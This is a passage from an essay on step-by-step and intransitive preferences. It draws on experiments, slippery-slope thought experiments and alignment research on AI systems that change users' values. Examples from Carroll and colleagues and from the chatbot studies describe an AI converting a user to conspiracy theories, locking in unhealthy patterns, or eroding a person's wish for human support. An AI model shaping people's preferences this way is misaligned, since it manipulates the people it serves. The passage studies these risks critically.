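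Elson also objects to Tenenbaum and Raffman's claim that Alice's case is not just a version of the heap paradox. They argue that she is deciding at each step whether the money makes up for the extra pain, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson replies that this comparison can be vague too, with a zone of unclear steps between those worth taking and those not worth taking. If Alice stops outside the zone, she has definitely not done as well as she could. Inside it, no setting is definitely better than another, so she can pick any of them.

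Elson rejects the assumption that all of Alice's step preferences are right. His explanation could let her stop at much the same settings as Tenenbaum and Raffman's does. The two views differ mainly over people like Barry. If his pain is already beyond Elson's zone, even a single injection is a bad bargain, however reasonable accepting it seems. Elson's view is also hard to apply to Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker, because if every cigarette is alike, there is no zone in which smoking gradually stops being worthwhile.

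Chappell's post *Do we have Vague Projects?* questions whether people have such projects. An author usually wants to write a better book and to spend less time on it, not just to write one that is "good enough". Chappell suggests asking whether a vague word describes what someone fundamentally wants or is only a convenient label for wanting more or less of something. The one possible exception he gives is a child on a first flight who longs to be inside a cloud. If Alice's interest in avoiding pain is also a matter of degree, as Chappell holds, she has no separate project that could permit her to stop.

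### Where Nadia may stop

Nadia's eleven judgments compare neighbouring states and the two ends of the series, which is not enough to apply all of these accounts. Suppose she also likes states 1 to 5 more than both state 0 and state 10, and likes states 6 to 9 less than state 0. She prefers state 4 to every earlier state, but she prefers state 2 to state 5 because going from 2 to 5 means handing over her appointments, shopping and meals.

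| Account | Where Nadia may stop | Why not take one more step? |
|---|---|---|
| MacIntosh | State 10, if her preferences really are intransitive | Before state 10, she has no reason not to |
| Quinn | The state she reasonably planned on, such as 4 | She knew she would want to go on when she made the plan |
| Portmore | Any state from 1 to 5, but no further than she has resolved to go | She would be giving in to the temptation she resolved to resist |
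| White, using Carlson's rule | State 4 | It would not have been reasonable to plan on state 5, because she prefers state 2 |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | Any state with enough free time and enough control, perhaps 2 to 5 | Her project of running her own life permits her to refuse |
| Andreou | Any state she finds acceptable in itself, perhaps 0 to 6 | Her appraisal of where she is heading can outweigh her preference for the next state |
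| Elson | The zone where it is unclear whether handovers are still worthwhile, perhaps 3 to 5 | It may not be worth it, even if she thinks it is |

Carlson's rule gives the most definite answer, but it oddly treats preferences for earlier and later states differently. It rules out state 5 because Nadia prefers an earlier state, yet accepts state 4 even though she prefers a later one. If a state were ruled out whenever she preferred any other state to it, she would have nowhere to stop. That is a reason to ignore some of her preferences, but it does not clearly justify ignoring the ones for later states.

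Tenenbaum and Raffman's account may not fit all ten of Nadia's steps, because their permissions apply only when no single act is known to be decisive. Nadia might know that she could never feel in charge of her life if an assistant answered her friends. In that case she is required, not merely permitted, to refuse the last handover, as with stopping at the seventh shop.

If Nadia has told the assistant that she plans to stop at state 4, Quinn's view clearly implies that it should leave the plan alone unless something happens that she did not foresee. Her wish for state 5 does not count, because she expected it. Portmore's view explains why Nadia should not change her mind, but it does not explain why the assistant should not start planning her meals without asking. She would then be in a state she prefers to state 4, much as if she had taken the pill. Ruling this out requires another reason,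 such as that the decision is hers to make.

If she has no plan, the assistant could use Carlson's rule, but it would have to ask her about states that are not neighbours. If it worked down from state 10 and compared each state with the earliest ones first, it would find state 4 after ten more questions. It could instead use Andreou's account and ask her whether each of the eleven states would be acceptable in itself. Her answers might rule out states 7 to 10, but the assistant still would not know which of the others to choose. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, it would not need to choose. It could let her stop wherever she liked in the acceptable range, and it should not treat her preference for the next state as a reason to keep pressing her.

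All of this depends on Nadia knowing that more offers are coming. If the assistant presents each handover as the only one, she is in much the same position as the man with amnesia. She could then accept all ten without making an unreasonable choice, and the assistant would be responsible for where she ended up.

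## When the steps change the person who judges

Alice wants the same things at setting 300 as she did at setting 0, so a plan she made at the start still serves her values when she gets there. Other series change what a person wants, as when the handovers made Nadia lose her taste for planning her own weekends. She can accept every step towards a state she once rejected without ever having cyclic preferences, because her preferences change slightly between handovers.

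### A million dollars a pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi, as a pacifist, would refuse. But if the pill lowered his reluctance to kill by only 1%, he would take it for the same payment, because he would be hardly any more dangerous and could give the money to charity. Alexander then has him receive the same offer again.

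Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would agree to five pills, because at 95% of his pacifism he could still be sure of living by his ideals. But the 95% Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism, decides whether to take the sixth. If every version is comfortable losing another 5 points, the 95% Gandhi will go down to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and so on until Gandhi is killing everyone in sight.

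None of these versions needs to have cyclic preferences. Suppose each version adds 1 point for every $1 million and subtracts 3 points for every percentage point of pacifism lost beyond the 5 he is comfortable with.

| Who is judging | Stop at 100% | Stop at 95% | Stop at 90% | Stop at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi at 100% | 0 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Gandhi at 95% | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Gandhi at 90% | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

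Each row is an ordinary ranking, but the best place to stop moves down whenever Gandhi gets closer to it. The original Gandhi gives a score of −185 to the end of the series, where he would have $100 million and no pacifism left.

Alexander suggests drawing a line in advance at what he calls a Schelling point. The exact place may be arbitrary, but it matters once Gandhi has committed to it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. This resembles Quinn's plan for someone with fixed preferences, but is harder to justify to the person it restrains. The 95% Gandhi no longer fully shares the oath's purpose and would like to swear a new one at 90%. He sees the old oath as a restriction imposed by a stricter man, so he may keep it only because the friend would otherwise destroy his possessions.

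Foresight could partly replace the oath. On the figures above, suppose there are 100 pills and every version of Gandhi reasons backwards from the last pill. Gandhi then stops at 96%, with $4 million. He knows that if he took another pill, later versions would carry on to 88%, which he rates 1 point lower than stopping. Alexander describes similar reasoning in someone who wants to stop playing a computer game at midnight. Playing for ten more minutes always looks better than stopping, but the player can treat the choice as one between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night.

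This protection is fragile. If 96 pills were on offer instead of 100, the original Gandhi would refuse even the first, because taking it would lead him to take eight. With the oath, he gets $5 million in both cases.

### Letting a better version of the person decide

Gandhi's pills make him worse by his own standards. Other changes make people better informed or wiser, and it would be odd to give someone's present self the final say over those. To take such changes into account, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that most of them would then want the same thing.

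In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, he names three directions for extrapolating one person's wishes: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control. His simplest example involves only more knowledge. A friend asks you for orange juice, you find only lemonade, and you bring it because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. He intends the full proposal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are confident they can aim it at a very complicated goal, and he advises against trying it on their first advanced AI.

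Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built such an AI. Following their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and nobody today would want those values fixed forever. They needed a rule for how values may change. But he also imagines them looking at the result of their extrapolation before acting on it. They would have been horrified that it contained so few glorious deaths, and would have rejected it even though they accepted the method that produced it.

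As a safeguard, he considers letting a single person see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". That person could catch a disastrous error in the extrapolation, but a Greek in that position might also say "stop" because the result had no battles. Yudkowsky accepts that such a check creates a temptation to override the result, which would defeat the purpose of extrapolating.

He also discusses someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings run in a circle. An AI could work out what this person would ask for after learning about the circle. If the answer depended heavily on how someone explained the circle, the AI could use something simpler, such as the topping the person would pick when offered all three at once. Nadia could learn about her own circle in an afternoon and still be much the same person, whereas years of reflection might change her values considerably.

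### Seven versions of Stuart Armstrong

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong does not trust even his own extrapolated wishes. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), he imagines a series of selves, each of whom remakes himself as he thinks best.

| Self | What he decides |
|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | To value other people more |
| Armstrong 2 | To be perfectly altruistic towards people, and to care more about animals |
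| Armstrong 3 | To care equally about all sentient creatures, because he sees no reason to favour humans |
| Armstrong 4 | To care about all living things, because it is unclear what counts as sentient |
| Armstrong 5 | To care about everything worthwhile, including art, because it is unclear what counts as living |
| Armstrong 6 | To value everything, because anything may be beautiful to someone |
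| Armstrong 7 | To try to destroy all life, because animals kill each other and damage valuable rocks, and to keep the remaining objects in stasis |

Armstrong says only that such a drift is possible. In his view, you may be able to rely on your ideal self to act well, but not to choose well whom to become next. If his later values conflicted badly with his present ones, he would want the present ones to take priority.

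An imaginary critic in the post objects that Armstrong 7's values are the ones Armstrong would reach by a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong gives this no weight. Torture could make him accept any values, so the fact that some values grew out of his own is no reason to adopt them. Now that he knows where the path leads, he would change it, although he isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives, or learning more. Similarly, when Nadia looks at state 10, she knows that she must reject some handover, but not which one.

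Several readers replied that the steps are bad reasoning. They argued that an unclear boundary between sentient and other creatures does not make all living things equally important, and that "value everything worthwhile" is circular. One reader pointed out that the steps rely on confusing caring more with caring about more things. If each self reasons better than the one before, he should notice such mistakes. These replies address only this series, and Armstrong's worry still holds if there is any series whose steps look sound to the people taking them.

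The readers also didn't agree on which change went wrong. One blamed the first, because getting the early changes right without knowing what you were doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Another blamed the last, because the others at least had reasons behind them. A third imagined showing the series to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which change is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make them a little cleverer, so the AI asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

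### Should the first self have a veto?

The simplest protection would be to let Armstrong 1 reject where the steps lead. One reader suggested that the AI should treat each change in a person's values as an action with consequences, and not make the first change if the person would object to those consequences. This would rule out Armstrong 7. But the same reader noted that a profoundly racist person would never accept a non-racist version of their values.

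Another reader imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He is right about where the argument leads but wrong to think that this would be bad. Letting the first self veto later values would protect this man's prejudices as securely as it protects Armstrong from coming to want to destroy all life. The reader concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments, since his present values may imply things he would find even more absurd. But that gives Armstrong's horror at the seventh self no more weight than the man's horror at women's rights.

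Another proposal is for the AI to simulate an argument between the first self and the last. If Armstrong 7 convinces Armstrong 1, Armstrong 7's values count as Armstrong's own. If Armstrong 1 would accept the values of Armstrong 4 but not those of Armstrong 7, the extrapolation stops where he is no longer convinced. This could in principle separate the two cases, because the eighteenth-century man might be convinced even if Armstrong 1 was not.

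Critics asked how the AI would distinguish convincing someone from hypnotising them, especially if Armstrong 7 considered hypnosis an efficient way to explain things. The proposer answered that neither side may use a method that the other side would call manipulation if it had all the facts. A critic replied that deciding which facts are morally relevant is a large part of the original problem. Someone then suggested limiting both sides to written if-then statements with probabilities attached, but doubted that this would persuade many racists, and one contributor was willing to accept that some racists would never be persuaded.

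Another reader would keep Armstrong 1 involved throughout, so that Armstrong 2 argues his case to Armstrong 1 before there is an Armstrong 3. That is safer than letting each self authorise the next. But every argument Armstrong 1 accepts also changes him a little, so after enough of them he could end up judging as Armstrong 7 would.

Another proposal was to cap the number of changes at two or three and let the person's extrapolated self adjust the cap later. With three changes, the AI would act on the values of Armstrong 4, who cares about all living things, which is far from Armstrong 1's values but not horrifying. But Armstrong 4 could then approve three more changes, which would lead to Armstrong 7. Armstrong 4 is like the 95% Gandhi who wants to swear a new oath at 90%. If Armstrong 1 were the only one who could approve more changes, the cap would become a veto that he reconsiders from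 time to time, and it would protect old prejudices as any other veto does.

One test for bad changes gives neither the earlier nor the later self full authority. In the discussion under *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a contributor proposes discounting an addict's desire for heroin if the person's past selves would want it gone and the person would be glad afterwards to have lost it. This works for heroin, and it would also count against Gandhi's fading reluctance to kill. But the test would discount a former racist's new tolerance too, because their past self would want it gone and they would probably be glad if they lost it.

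### Judging from the start, the end or every point

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model these disagreements mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the AI's actions can change a person's values, and each set of values assigns its own reward to every action. The AI tries to maximize the total reward over a period, so someone must first decide which set of values determines the rewards.

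The main example is Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them once they had converted him. He rates each showing −100 before conversion and +100 afterward. If the AI scores each showing by Bob's values at the time, the first scores −100 and every later one +100. Three showings total +100, so the AI converts him.

The table compares four of their standards on Bob's case, assuming that he starts out unconverted, and on Gandhi's pills, using the scores above.

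| Whose values count | What the AI does with Bob | How many pills Gandhi takes |
|---|---|---|
| The starting self's | Shows him nothing | 5 |
| The final self's | Converts him | 100 |
| Those of each self at the time of the action | Converts him, given at least three showings | 100 |
| Those of every possible self, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Shows him nothing | 5 to 7 |

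Judging by each man's starting values looks best here only because we approve of those values. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

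Judging by the person's original values does not even prevent unwelcome change. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants most of all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points at every step as measured by his new values.

Judging from the end gives the AI a reason to produce whichever final self is easiest to please. Even one showing is enough to justify converting Bob, because the converted Bob approves of it. Judging each moment by the self who lives through it seems fairer, but has a similar result whenever later gains outweigh early objections.

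Requiring every possible self to agree avoids both problems, but it can leave the AI unable to do anything, as with Bob, whose unconverted self objects to any showing. The standard is more useful for Gandhi, because all his versions like the first few pills and disagree only about how far to go. The original Gandhi rates seven pills 1 point above none and eight pills 1 point below none. In Armstrong's series, unanimity would probably prevent even the early changes if Armstrong 6 already cared as much about rocks as about people. Unanimity would also let a racist block his own improvement, as a veto for the first self would.

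Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They class extrapolated volition among those that trust one privileged set of values, which someone first has to choose. They also show that scores alone can't determine whether a change is desirable, because a different story with the same scores as Bob's could make the change look desirable. For example, a teenager might dislike the first month of piano lessons and love every later month. The teenager differs from Bob in how the change came about and whether the new interest is worth having, and the scores include neither.

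### Approval from the last self

Kanwal and Tran nevertheless make later approval one of the conditions in *Constructive Alignment*. An AI may follow a path only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole path, judged by their final preferences, would stay below a set limit. This depends in particular on whether the person would rather have had some readily available alternative. Kanwal and Tran include the condition because people often regret what pleased them at the time and come to value what felt like a burden, which is a good reason to listen to the piano student after a year of lessons rather than after a week.

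In the cases above, this condition excludes very little, because the more completely a series changes a person, the more easily it meets it. The Gandhi with no pacifism left is delighted with his $100 million. Armstrong 7 presumably has no complaint about becoming Armstrong 7. If the handovers have removed Nadia's interest in choosing books and writing to friends, she may be content in state 10.

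Kanwal and Tran recognise that the verdict depends on when someone asks for it, and they mention requiring approval over a longer window instead. In Gandhi's case, the window would have to be very long. By the scores above, every version at 38% or below would rather have all the money and no pacifism than have taken no pills, so a window covering the last third of the series would include no objectors.

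One of the other conditions in their framework does stop Gandhi. It limits how far a person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline, such as no intervention. Kanwal and Tran describe part of this as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the whole gap from the baseline at each moment. A true speed limit of 1 point a week would let Gandhi lose all his pacifism in under two years. A cap of 5 points on the gap would stop him at 95%, however slowly he took the pills.

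A second part adds up the gaps over time. Oddly, this means that a change everyone accepts could use up the budget just by lasting. If Gandhi takes one pill a week for five weeks, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If he then stays at 95% for ten more weeks without taking another pill, the total rises to 65.

Kanwal and Tran also forbid the AI to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate, which would protect Bob from conspiracy theories. It would not help Gandhi or Armstrong, who need not believe anything false. The limit on total change protects them instead, but it is measured against the person the AI hasn't influenced, so it has the same weakness as the first self's veto. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

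### Five minutes a day with a chatbot

Ordinary use of AI can also change whom a person wants to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with short conversations and a month-long trial in collaboration with OpenAI.

In the short experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Of the 944 people in the analysis, 529 talked to an AI and 415 to a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted a human and among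 those who had wanted an AI.

In the longer trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human.

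| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's initial preference for AI, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the group that could talk about anything. The odds of choosing a human were 44% lower in the personal group than in the non-personal group. The adjustment matters because 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. 2,539 people had enrolled, so the 981 may not be typical of those who began. Participants reported what they would choose, which may differ from what they do when they are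 upset.

The results don't show whether people's values changed or whether they only learned something. In the short experiments, people who talked to an AI thought much better of its emotional support afterwards. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating it as highly as those who had wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. If they had underrated it at first, their opinion changed because they knew more, and Yudkowsky's extrapolation is meant to include such changes. It is harder to explain in this way why the personal group became less willing to choose a human, since they had spent the month learning what ChatGPT was like, and their friends were still as good at listening as before.

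Whether Nadia's earlier or later opinion should count for more depends on which of the two explanations is right. If she has discovered that the assistant is good company, her later opinion is better informed. If daily conversations with it have weakened her interest in her friends, that change produced her later contentment, which is therefore weak evidence that the change was good for her. She would give the same answer in both cases if asked only at the end.

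No single conversation in the trial looks harmful, and people may not mean to start seeking emotional support from a chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, also by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), describes how someone who wants help with a tense email may end up venting about a colleague and find the reply comforting. The researchers criticise a 2025 California law on companion chatbots for regulating individual interactions when the risk lies in their accumulated effect. One of their proposals would require companies to tell new users that the conversations may reduce their preference for human support. Nadia would then hear about the possible change while she still wanted to answer her friends herself, and could decide in advance how much change she would accept.

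## How choices differ when people see the steps or the whole

Nadia and Alice are imaginary, but *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) suggests that real people sometimes choose as they do, and gives the example of someone buying a car. The buyer starts with the simplest model, at $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference looks negligible. The buyer then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and so on, until the car has every accessory and costs $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because he isn't willing to pay $504 for the extras together.

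Tversky points out that people rarely notice such patterns in their own choices. Someone who has picked the second option over the first and the third over the second usually has no occasion to compare the third with the first, which may no longer be available. He designed two experiments that include this comparison.

### Gambles and college applicants

The first experiment used five gambles. Each paid a prize with some probability and otherwise paid nothing.

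| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. He expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to choose gamble e over gamble a because e's chance of winning is clearly better.

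Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a first session, knowing they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money. Eight showed the expected pattern, and Tversky invited them back for five weekly sessions. They chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight made choices that formed cycles, always in the direction he had predicted. One of the six chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

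The size of the steps mattered. Of another 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences between neighbouring chances, and 8 did when he cut the differences between neighbouring prizes from 25 cents to 10.

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants. Tversky told them that intellectual ability would matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The applicants formed a series in which each was slightly cleverer than the one before, but less emotionally stable and less socially skilled. He retested the 15 students who showed the expected pattern, using applicants spaced to suit their earlier answers. These students picked the less clever applicant in 140 of 180 choices between neighbours, but the cleverer one in 43 of 45 choices between the two ends of the series.

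None of these 15 students had realised that their preferences were intransitive. A few denied it and asked to see the record. One who saw his own cycles said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule the students seemed to be following, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". Most participants said that people's preferences are transitive and ought to be. So they rejected the cycle but not the way of choosing that produced it, and they did not know which choice to take back.

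### Is the pattern only noise?

Tversky counted a person as preferring a to b if they chose a more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how this method can find cyclic preferences in someone who never has them. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places, and she picks the one closest to where she teaches that day. She ends up choosing the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

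| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her preferences are orderly on each day, and the cycle comes from combining them across days, just as the cycle in Ben, Carla and Dev's household came from combining votes.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Suppose a person always chooses from some consistent ranking, though perhaps not always the same one. Whenever that ranking puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c. It follows that

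P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1,

where P is how often the person makes each choice. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c only 70% would fail, although a simple majority count would find nothing wrong.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight selected students, six exceeded the limit, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. For example, if the choices of the student described above came from shifting but consistent rankings, the four figures for neighbours imply that he should choose a over e at least 25% of the time, or 5 times in 20. He did so 3 times, a shortfall that chance could easily explain. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected in advance, using prizes adjusted for inflation and two further sets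 of gambles. Only one student clearly failed the test. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists two more replications that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

This adds another possible explanation of Nadia's answers. Suppose her ranking is consistent every day and always puts state 0 above state 10. Each day she rejects exactly one of the ten handovers, but which one depends on her mood. She then accepts any particular handover on nine days out of ten. If the assistant asks about each handover on a different day, there is about a 35% chance that she accepts all ten, although she would not have accepted them all on any single day.

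A model of shifting rankings can fit the choices without being the true explanation, and Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model with intransitive preferences might fit them too. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to separate the two explanations. People choose slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make most of their errors. If cycles came only from errors, they should usually include some slow choices.

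Their method counts a person as really preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x more often than y among the choices made within that limit. They applied it to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 participants. Among the sets of gambles where the method could identify every preference, an average of 19% formed real cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the most common cycles, people accepted each small trade-off but rejected the combined result. For example, they repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up much of that chance to get the original prize back.

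*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Tversky's data and four replications. It reports that earlier analyses of the replications found strong evidence that about a quarter of the participants were not choosing from consistent but shifting rankings. Cycles like Nadia's therefore seem to be real but far from universal, even in experiments designed to produce them. An assistant that sees such a cycle should first check whether Nadia gives the same answers when asked again.

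### Three stages of a shortcut

One of Tversky's students described how he had chosen. Neighbouring gambles differed only slightly, so he picked the higher prize, but a and e differed a lot, so he picked the better chance. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe this kind of choice as a procedure with three stages, which they take from the economist Ariel Rubinstein:

1. If one option is better in every respect, choose it.
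2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in the other, ignore the first and choose by the second.
3. If neither stage settles the matter, use some other rule, such as choosing by whatever matters most.

The employer who scored applicants X, Y and Z for intelligence and experience followed this procedure. No applicant was better than another in both respects, so the first stage never settled the choice.

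| Comparison | Intelligence | Experience | Deciding stage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 and 3, similar | 6 and 4, different | Second | X |
| Y and Z | 3 and 4, similar | 4 and 2, different | Second | Y |
| X and Z | 2 and 4, different | 6 and 2, different | Third | Z |

The third comparison is as one-sided as the first two. It leaves out experience, even though the gap in experience between X and Z is twice the gap that decided each of the other choices. A person who compares the two ends of a series directly may still not weigh everything.

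The shortcut saves effort because people find it easier to compare money with money and pain with pain than money with pain. Alice never has to decide whether $10,000 is worth the extra discomfort of the next setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore add that the shortcut may stop working near the top of the dial, where she is comparing $9,900,000 with $9,910,000. If those sums also look similar to her, the second stage no longer gives her a reason to advance, and the payments would have to grow to keep her going.

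People's preferences can also form cycles when they ignore nothing. Suppose a car buyer can add ten accessories at $50 each, and each is worth 1 point to him. He counts every price difference, but he counts small ones less than in proportion to their size. An extra $50 lowers an option's score by 0.2 points, $100 by 0.8, and $500 by 20. He therefore gains 0.8 points each time he adds one accessory, but loses 10 if he compares having all ten with having none. Tversky proved that when options differ in three or more respects, someone who chooses by adding up the differences is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if each difference counts in strict proportion to its size.

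Tversky doubted that such shortcuts are necessarily irrational. They usually lead to roughly the choice a person would make after weighing everything, and he had designed his gambles to exploit the cases where they don't. Voorhoeve and Binmore agree that the shortcut is often sensible, but not when the situation is built to exploit it and a better method would take only reasonable effort. An assistant that offers Nadia one small handover at a time creates that kind of situation, even if nobody intended it to.

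### Choosing one thing at a time

The shortcut concerns how people compare two options. People also differ in how many decisions they consider together. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) call this grouping "bracketing" in *Choice Bracketing*. Someone who brackets narrowly makes each choice in isolation, while someone who brackets broadly considers the consequences of all the choices together.

Suppose a shopper wants as many pairs of one apple and one orange as possible, and has $6 to spend at each of two shops. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2 at the first shop, and the prices are reversed at the second. A narrow bracketer buys two of each fruit at each shop and gets four pairs. A broad bracketer buys six apples at the first shop and six oranges at the second, and gets six pairs.

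*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports experiments in which participants made some decisions in one part and others in two parts that they only needed to add together. In a shopping task, participants could solve the problem when they saw it as a single decision, and 91% of their purchases earned the most money possible. When the decision came in two parts, they mostly bought what would have been best if each part had stood alone.

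The shopper with four pairs of fruit wanted more pairs all along and would change his purchases as soon as someone showed him the two shops together, so his preferences are not cyclic. Read and colleagues conclude that broad bracketing generally serves people better, but that people often don't do it even when they could.

Seeing everything together can also mislead. In *Diversification bias* (1995), Read and Loewenstein examine why people seek more variety when they make several choices at once than when they make them separately. Someone who picks her next four Friday dinners at once may include a dish she doesn't much like, even though she would have been happy to have her favourite each Friday. This is partly because people treat long intervals as if they were short, so she chooses as if she had to eat all four dinners in one evening.

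Other choices go wrong because each one changes the value of later ones. Suppose a person repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and button A always pays 3 cents more than button B. Each press of A also lowers what both buttons pay by a cent for the next ten presses. Someone who presses only B earns 10 cents every time. If they switch to A, the first press pays 13 cents, but after ten presses A pays 3 cents and B pays nothing. A still looks better, even to someone who considers the next few presses, because the first four presses after going back to B would pay only 0, 1, 2 and 3 cents.

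Melioration is the tendency to keep choosing whatever is more rewarding at the moment. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argue that it can make people's choices predictably worse by their own standards, possibly in areas such as exercise, saving and the use of leisure time. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, ran six procedures that paid volunteers for every choice, with the size or speed of the payment depending on their recent choices. In experiments of this kind, people often take the option that is better at the moment and earn less overall.

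*Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) defends this behaviour as a reasonable response to uncertainty. People who have not worked out that their current choice reduces later rewards can only judge each button by the reward it seems to give now.

Nadia could be in a similar position if letting the assistant answer a friend made her next conversation with that friend a little duller. Handing over each message would then look better than writing it herself, increasingly so as the friendship faded. Unlike people in the experiments where preferences shift, she would want good friendships as much as before. Comparing two neighbouring states would not reveal the problem unless she knew how each handover affected the activities she had kept.

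### Pricing the states from two baselines

Voorhoeve and Binmore propose a way for Alice to replace her step preferences with a ranking of the settings. She imagines being at setting 0 and decides how much money would make staying there as good as moving to some other setting. She might need $60,000 to give up setting 11, where she would have $110,000 and slight discomfort some of the time. But she might pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749, where she would have $7,490,000 and be in great or very great pain, so she ranks setting 11 above setting 749. Each setting she prices is far from the one she priced before, so that she isn't tempted to treat their pains as alike. For settings close to 0, she has to use a distant setting as the baseline instead.

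She then repeats the exercise from setting 1,000. If the two rankings disagree about a pair of settings, she reviews how she arrived at each judgment and decides which she trusts more. She can also compare the two settings directly if they are far enough apart.

Nadia could do the same with monthly payments. In the table below, a negative amount means she would pay to stay where she is.

| State | Payment that makes state 0 as good | Payment that makes state 10 as good |
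|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $150 |
| 2 | $90 | $200 |
| 5 | $60 | $240 |
| 8 | −$70 | $60 |
| 10 | −$150 | $0 |

Both columns rank state 10 last and state 8 second to last, so she has good reason to trust her rejection of the destination. The columns differ only on states 2 and 5. When she starts from state 0, she thinks about no longer planning her own meals, and when she starts from state 10, she thinks about having to book appointments and order groceries again. To resolve this difference, she has to decide how much each of these should count, but she now knows which activities to think about.

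Agreement between the two columns is much stronger evidence than a single column would have been. The method gives each state a number, so it produces a consistent ranking from any one baseline, even for a person who has no consistent ranking. It doesn't guarantee that the two columns will agree.

Quinn could object that the method never shows that Alice's step preferences are wrong, because it avoids asking about neighbouring settings. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that she has a reason to distrust those comparisons, which lead her to undervalue pain every time. This is a good reply if she has been ignoring the pain, but it is less persuasive if she has looked closely at each increase and still thinks accepting it for $10,000 is worthwhile.

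### Whether to live another year

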